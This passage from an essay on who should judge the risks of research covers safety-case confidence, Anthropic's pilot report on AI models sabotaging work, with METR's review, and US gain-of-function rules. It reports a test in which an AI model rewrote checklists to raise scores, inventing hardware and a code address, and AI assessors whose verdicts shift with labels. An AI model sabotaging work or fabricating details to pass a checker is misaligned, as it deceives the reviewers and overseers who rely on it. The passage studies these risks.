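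A debate still needs someone to judge who won. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reports that, in two-sided debates, human judges who said they had relevant experience were no better protected against a deliberately biased argument than other judges.

Barrett and colleagues also calculated how confident a developer must be in each part of a safety case. Their example was a small fragment of an argument about cyberattacks, with seven parts that all had to hold. If the parts are independent, the confidence in the whole is the confidences in the seven parts multiplied together. To be 95% sure of the whole, the developer must be about 99.3% sure of each part.

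If an author is 95% confident in each part of the argument, her confidence in the whole comes to only 70%. Hardly anyone can tell by introspection whether she is 95% or 99% sure of something, so a little wishful thinking about each part could lower her estimate of the chance of a flaw from 30% to 5%. A challenger should therefore question the confidence assigned to each part as well as the conclusion. Barrett and colleagues add that an argument with several independent routes to the same claim could need less confidence in each part.

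### A developer's report and its reviewers

In 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a pilot report on the risk that its models would sabotage people's work on their own initiative in ways that later contributed to a catastrophe. The report put the risk at "very low, but not completely negligible". Anthropic published two reviews with it, one by an internal team that hadn't written the report and one by METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models. Both reviewers agreed with the overall assessment of risk but criticised parts of the argument and evidence.

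METR's review is better than the developer's word alone, because METR could have disagreed in public. But METR was reviewing Anthropic's document rather than writing its own. A reviewer who begins with the developer's list of scenarios may miss what the developer missed, and one who begins with the developer's estimate of "very low" will tend to estimate close to it. Outside assessors could easily improve on this by writing down their own scenarios and estimates before opening the developer's report. Differences would show what the developer had left out, and agreement would be stronger evidence for the developer's assessment.

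### Who decides first in American biology

Governments can also take the decision away from authors. In July 2026 the White House approved new rules on dangerous biology, ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which replace a 2024 policy. (ASPR is the US health department's office for emergencies.)

New US rules on high-risk pathogen research ban federal funding for seven kinds of experiment, including work that could make a microbe spread more easily, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute over the rules. Fouchier's ferret experiments would presumably fall under the ban. It applies whatever risk the author estimates, so 100-fold disagreements about the risk don't need to be settled first.

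Someone must still notice that an experiment belongs to a banned or risky category, and the first people to do so are the researchers and their universities. They must identify any work that might produce a seriously harmful agent and weigh its risks and benefits before they apply for money. An independent government board then reviews projects that may involve the banned kinds of research, a job that funding agencies previously did themselves. NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) also mentions "independent, top-down assessments", which could catch projects that nobody volunteered. (NIH, the National Institutes of Health, is the main US funder of medical research.)

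So authors still assess their own work first, and the board is most useful if they refer doubtful cases to it. A researcher who flags her project risks losing it, but one who breaks the rules can lose her federal funding and be ineligible for new federal life sciences funding for up to five years. If she thinks someone is likely to check, she has good reason to flag too much.

Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reported that the new gain-of-function policy would take effect in mid-November 2026 and that agencies had 120 days to issue detailed guidance. The policy covers federal funding, and Congress would have to pass a law before the government could regulate privately funded work. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), which closed on October 19, proposed a separate biosafety policy that would give universities' own safety committees a stronger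 role. Those committees know the laboratories well, but their universities want the grants.

People on both sides of the debate over regulation have criticized the rules. Marc Lipsitch, who had argued against Fouchier and for stricter regulation, told Huxiu's source that the policy could turn out too lax or too strict, depending on how officials apply it. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, said it was meant to discourage all research into infectious disease. Forty projects that the government suspended in 2025 will stay suspended. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

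### Using AI to check authors

AI models may suit this task because they are cheap and quick, and have no career that depends on the paper. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial at NeurIPS 2024. Authors could submit a paper with its completed checklist, and GPT-4 commented on each of the 15 answers, including the one about effects on society.

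The assistant processed 234 submissions, some of them resubmissions of the same paper. Of the 63 authors who answered surveys before and after using it, 70% planned to change something. Three authors who submitted a paper twice changed their answer on societal impact from "not applicable" to "yes". But 20 of the 52 people who described problems said the assistant was inaccurate, and 14 found it too strict. It told every author to improve at least eight of the 15 answers, which makes it hard to tell which criticisms matter.

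It was also unreliable on research ethics, one of the subjects that matter most here. When Goldberg and colleagues ran the same papers several times, the scores on most questions varied less between runs than between papers. Scores on the research ethics question varied about as much between runs as between papers, so an author's score depended largely on chance.

The researchers then tested whether authors could cheat. They had another AI model rewrite the explanations in the checklists without changing the papers, and average scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions. This second model invented computer hardware and a web address for code that didn't exist. An assistant like this can help an honest author, but a conference that used it to judge authors would reward convincing explanations even when they were false.

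Newer models are far more capable than GPT-4, but capability doesn't remove the problem Yang found. Three of four AI agents drew different conclusions about vaccines and alcohol from identical numbers. Yang also tried giving one of them, GLM-5.2, clearer instructions. The exposure was harmful in these data.

| What the instructions added | "Harmful" when labelled a vaccine | "Harmful" when labelled alcohol |
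|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12% | 100% |
| Which effect to estimate | 28% | 100% |
| Also, which measurements came after the exposure | 46% | 100% |

Clearer instructions cut the gap from 88 percentage points to 54, which is still very large, and whoever gives them must already know the right method. GPT-5.6 Sol did much better without such help. It often applied the same rule whatever the result, and its yes-or-no conclusions in the medical and geopolitical tasks didn't depend on the label.

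An AI assessor has no stake in the researcher's method, but it may rate the method very differently depending on whether the researcher calls it an "accessibility tool" or an "impersonation tool". A simple check is to submit the same technical description under both names. If the estimated risk changes a lot, the model is responding to the label.

Asking many copies of a model to assess harm doesn't correct the model's mistaken beliefs, because every copy shares them. Barrett and colleagues had 50 copies of a small OpenAI model estimate how likely various objections to a safety case were to hold up. The copies agreed closely, and put seven of the eight objections at between 62% and 73%. The panel was also better calibrated than human forecasters on a selected set of forecasting questions, which is more reassuring than the copies' agreement. Using models from several companies, with people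 checking the models' reasons, would be safer than relying on models or people alone.

### What outsiders cost

When an outsider replaces the author as assessor, some of the author's knowledge is lost. She knows, for example, how her method performs with only three emails or in a language other than English, while an outsider would have to ask. This suggests that the author should supply the facts and someone else should estimate the harm. She should have a chance to correct errors before publication, but not a veto.

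Outside assessors can also be biased, as the arguments between AI developers and safety researchers show. It helps to choose assessors before anyone knows what they will conclude, to pay them the same whatever they conclude, and to ask them to declare their opinions on the subject as well as their financial interests.

Delay may be the largest drawback of panel review. Suppose a panel reviews 100 projects, two of which are dangerous. It stops 80% of the dangerous ones but also delays 10% of the safe ones by three months. On average, it will stop 1.6 dangerous projects and delay about ten safe ones, by a total of nearly two and a half years. That delay is well worth accepting to prevent a pandemic, but not to prevent some clumsy spam.

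A sensible system would review most papers only briefly. Every author could answer a few specific questions, and a person with no stake in the work could read the answers and a random sample of the papers whose authors ticked "not applicable". Without that sample, the system would depend on authors to recognise the risks that bias makes them miss. Work would get a full review if its worst outcome is very bad or if the author and the first reader disagree widely.

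### One paragraph, rewritten

Here is an invented example of what the researcher might write at first:

> Like any text generator, our method could be misused. We believe its benefits outweigh its risks, and we encourage practitioners to use it responsibly.

Nobody could ever show that this was wrong. It doesn't say who might misuse the method, how, or how likely that is, and it leaves the problem to unnamed practitioners. After listing harms with a fraud investigator who had no part in the project, and collecting the investigator's estimate before revealing her own, she might write this instead (the figures are invented too):

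> Someone who has five of a person's emails can use our method to write convincing messages in that person's name. We are most worried about payment fraud. Harassment by former partners and forged evidence in court are also possible, but we have not estimated how likely they are. We think there is a 10% chance that criminals will use this method, or a close copy, to steal more than $100,000 within five years. A fraud investigator with no stake in the project put the chance at 25%. We disagree mainly about spam filters, which caught 90% of our test emails. We did not try to evade the filters, and criminals will. If simple changes got more than half of the emails through, we would accept the higher figure. We are not releasing the code, which will slow down casual misuse but will not stop a skilled programmer from rebuilding the method from this paper.
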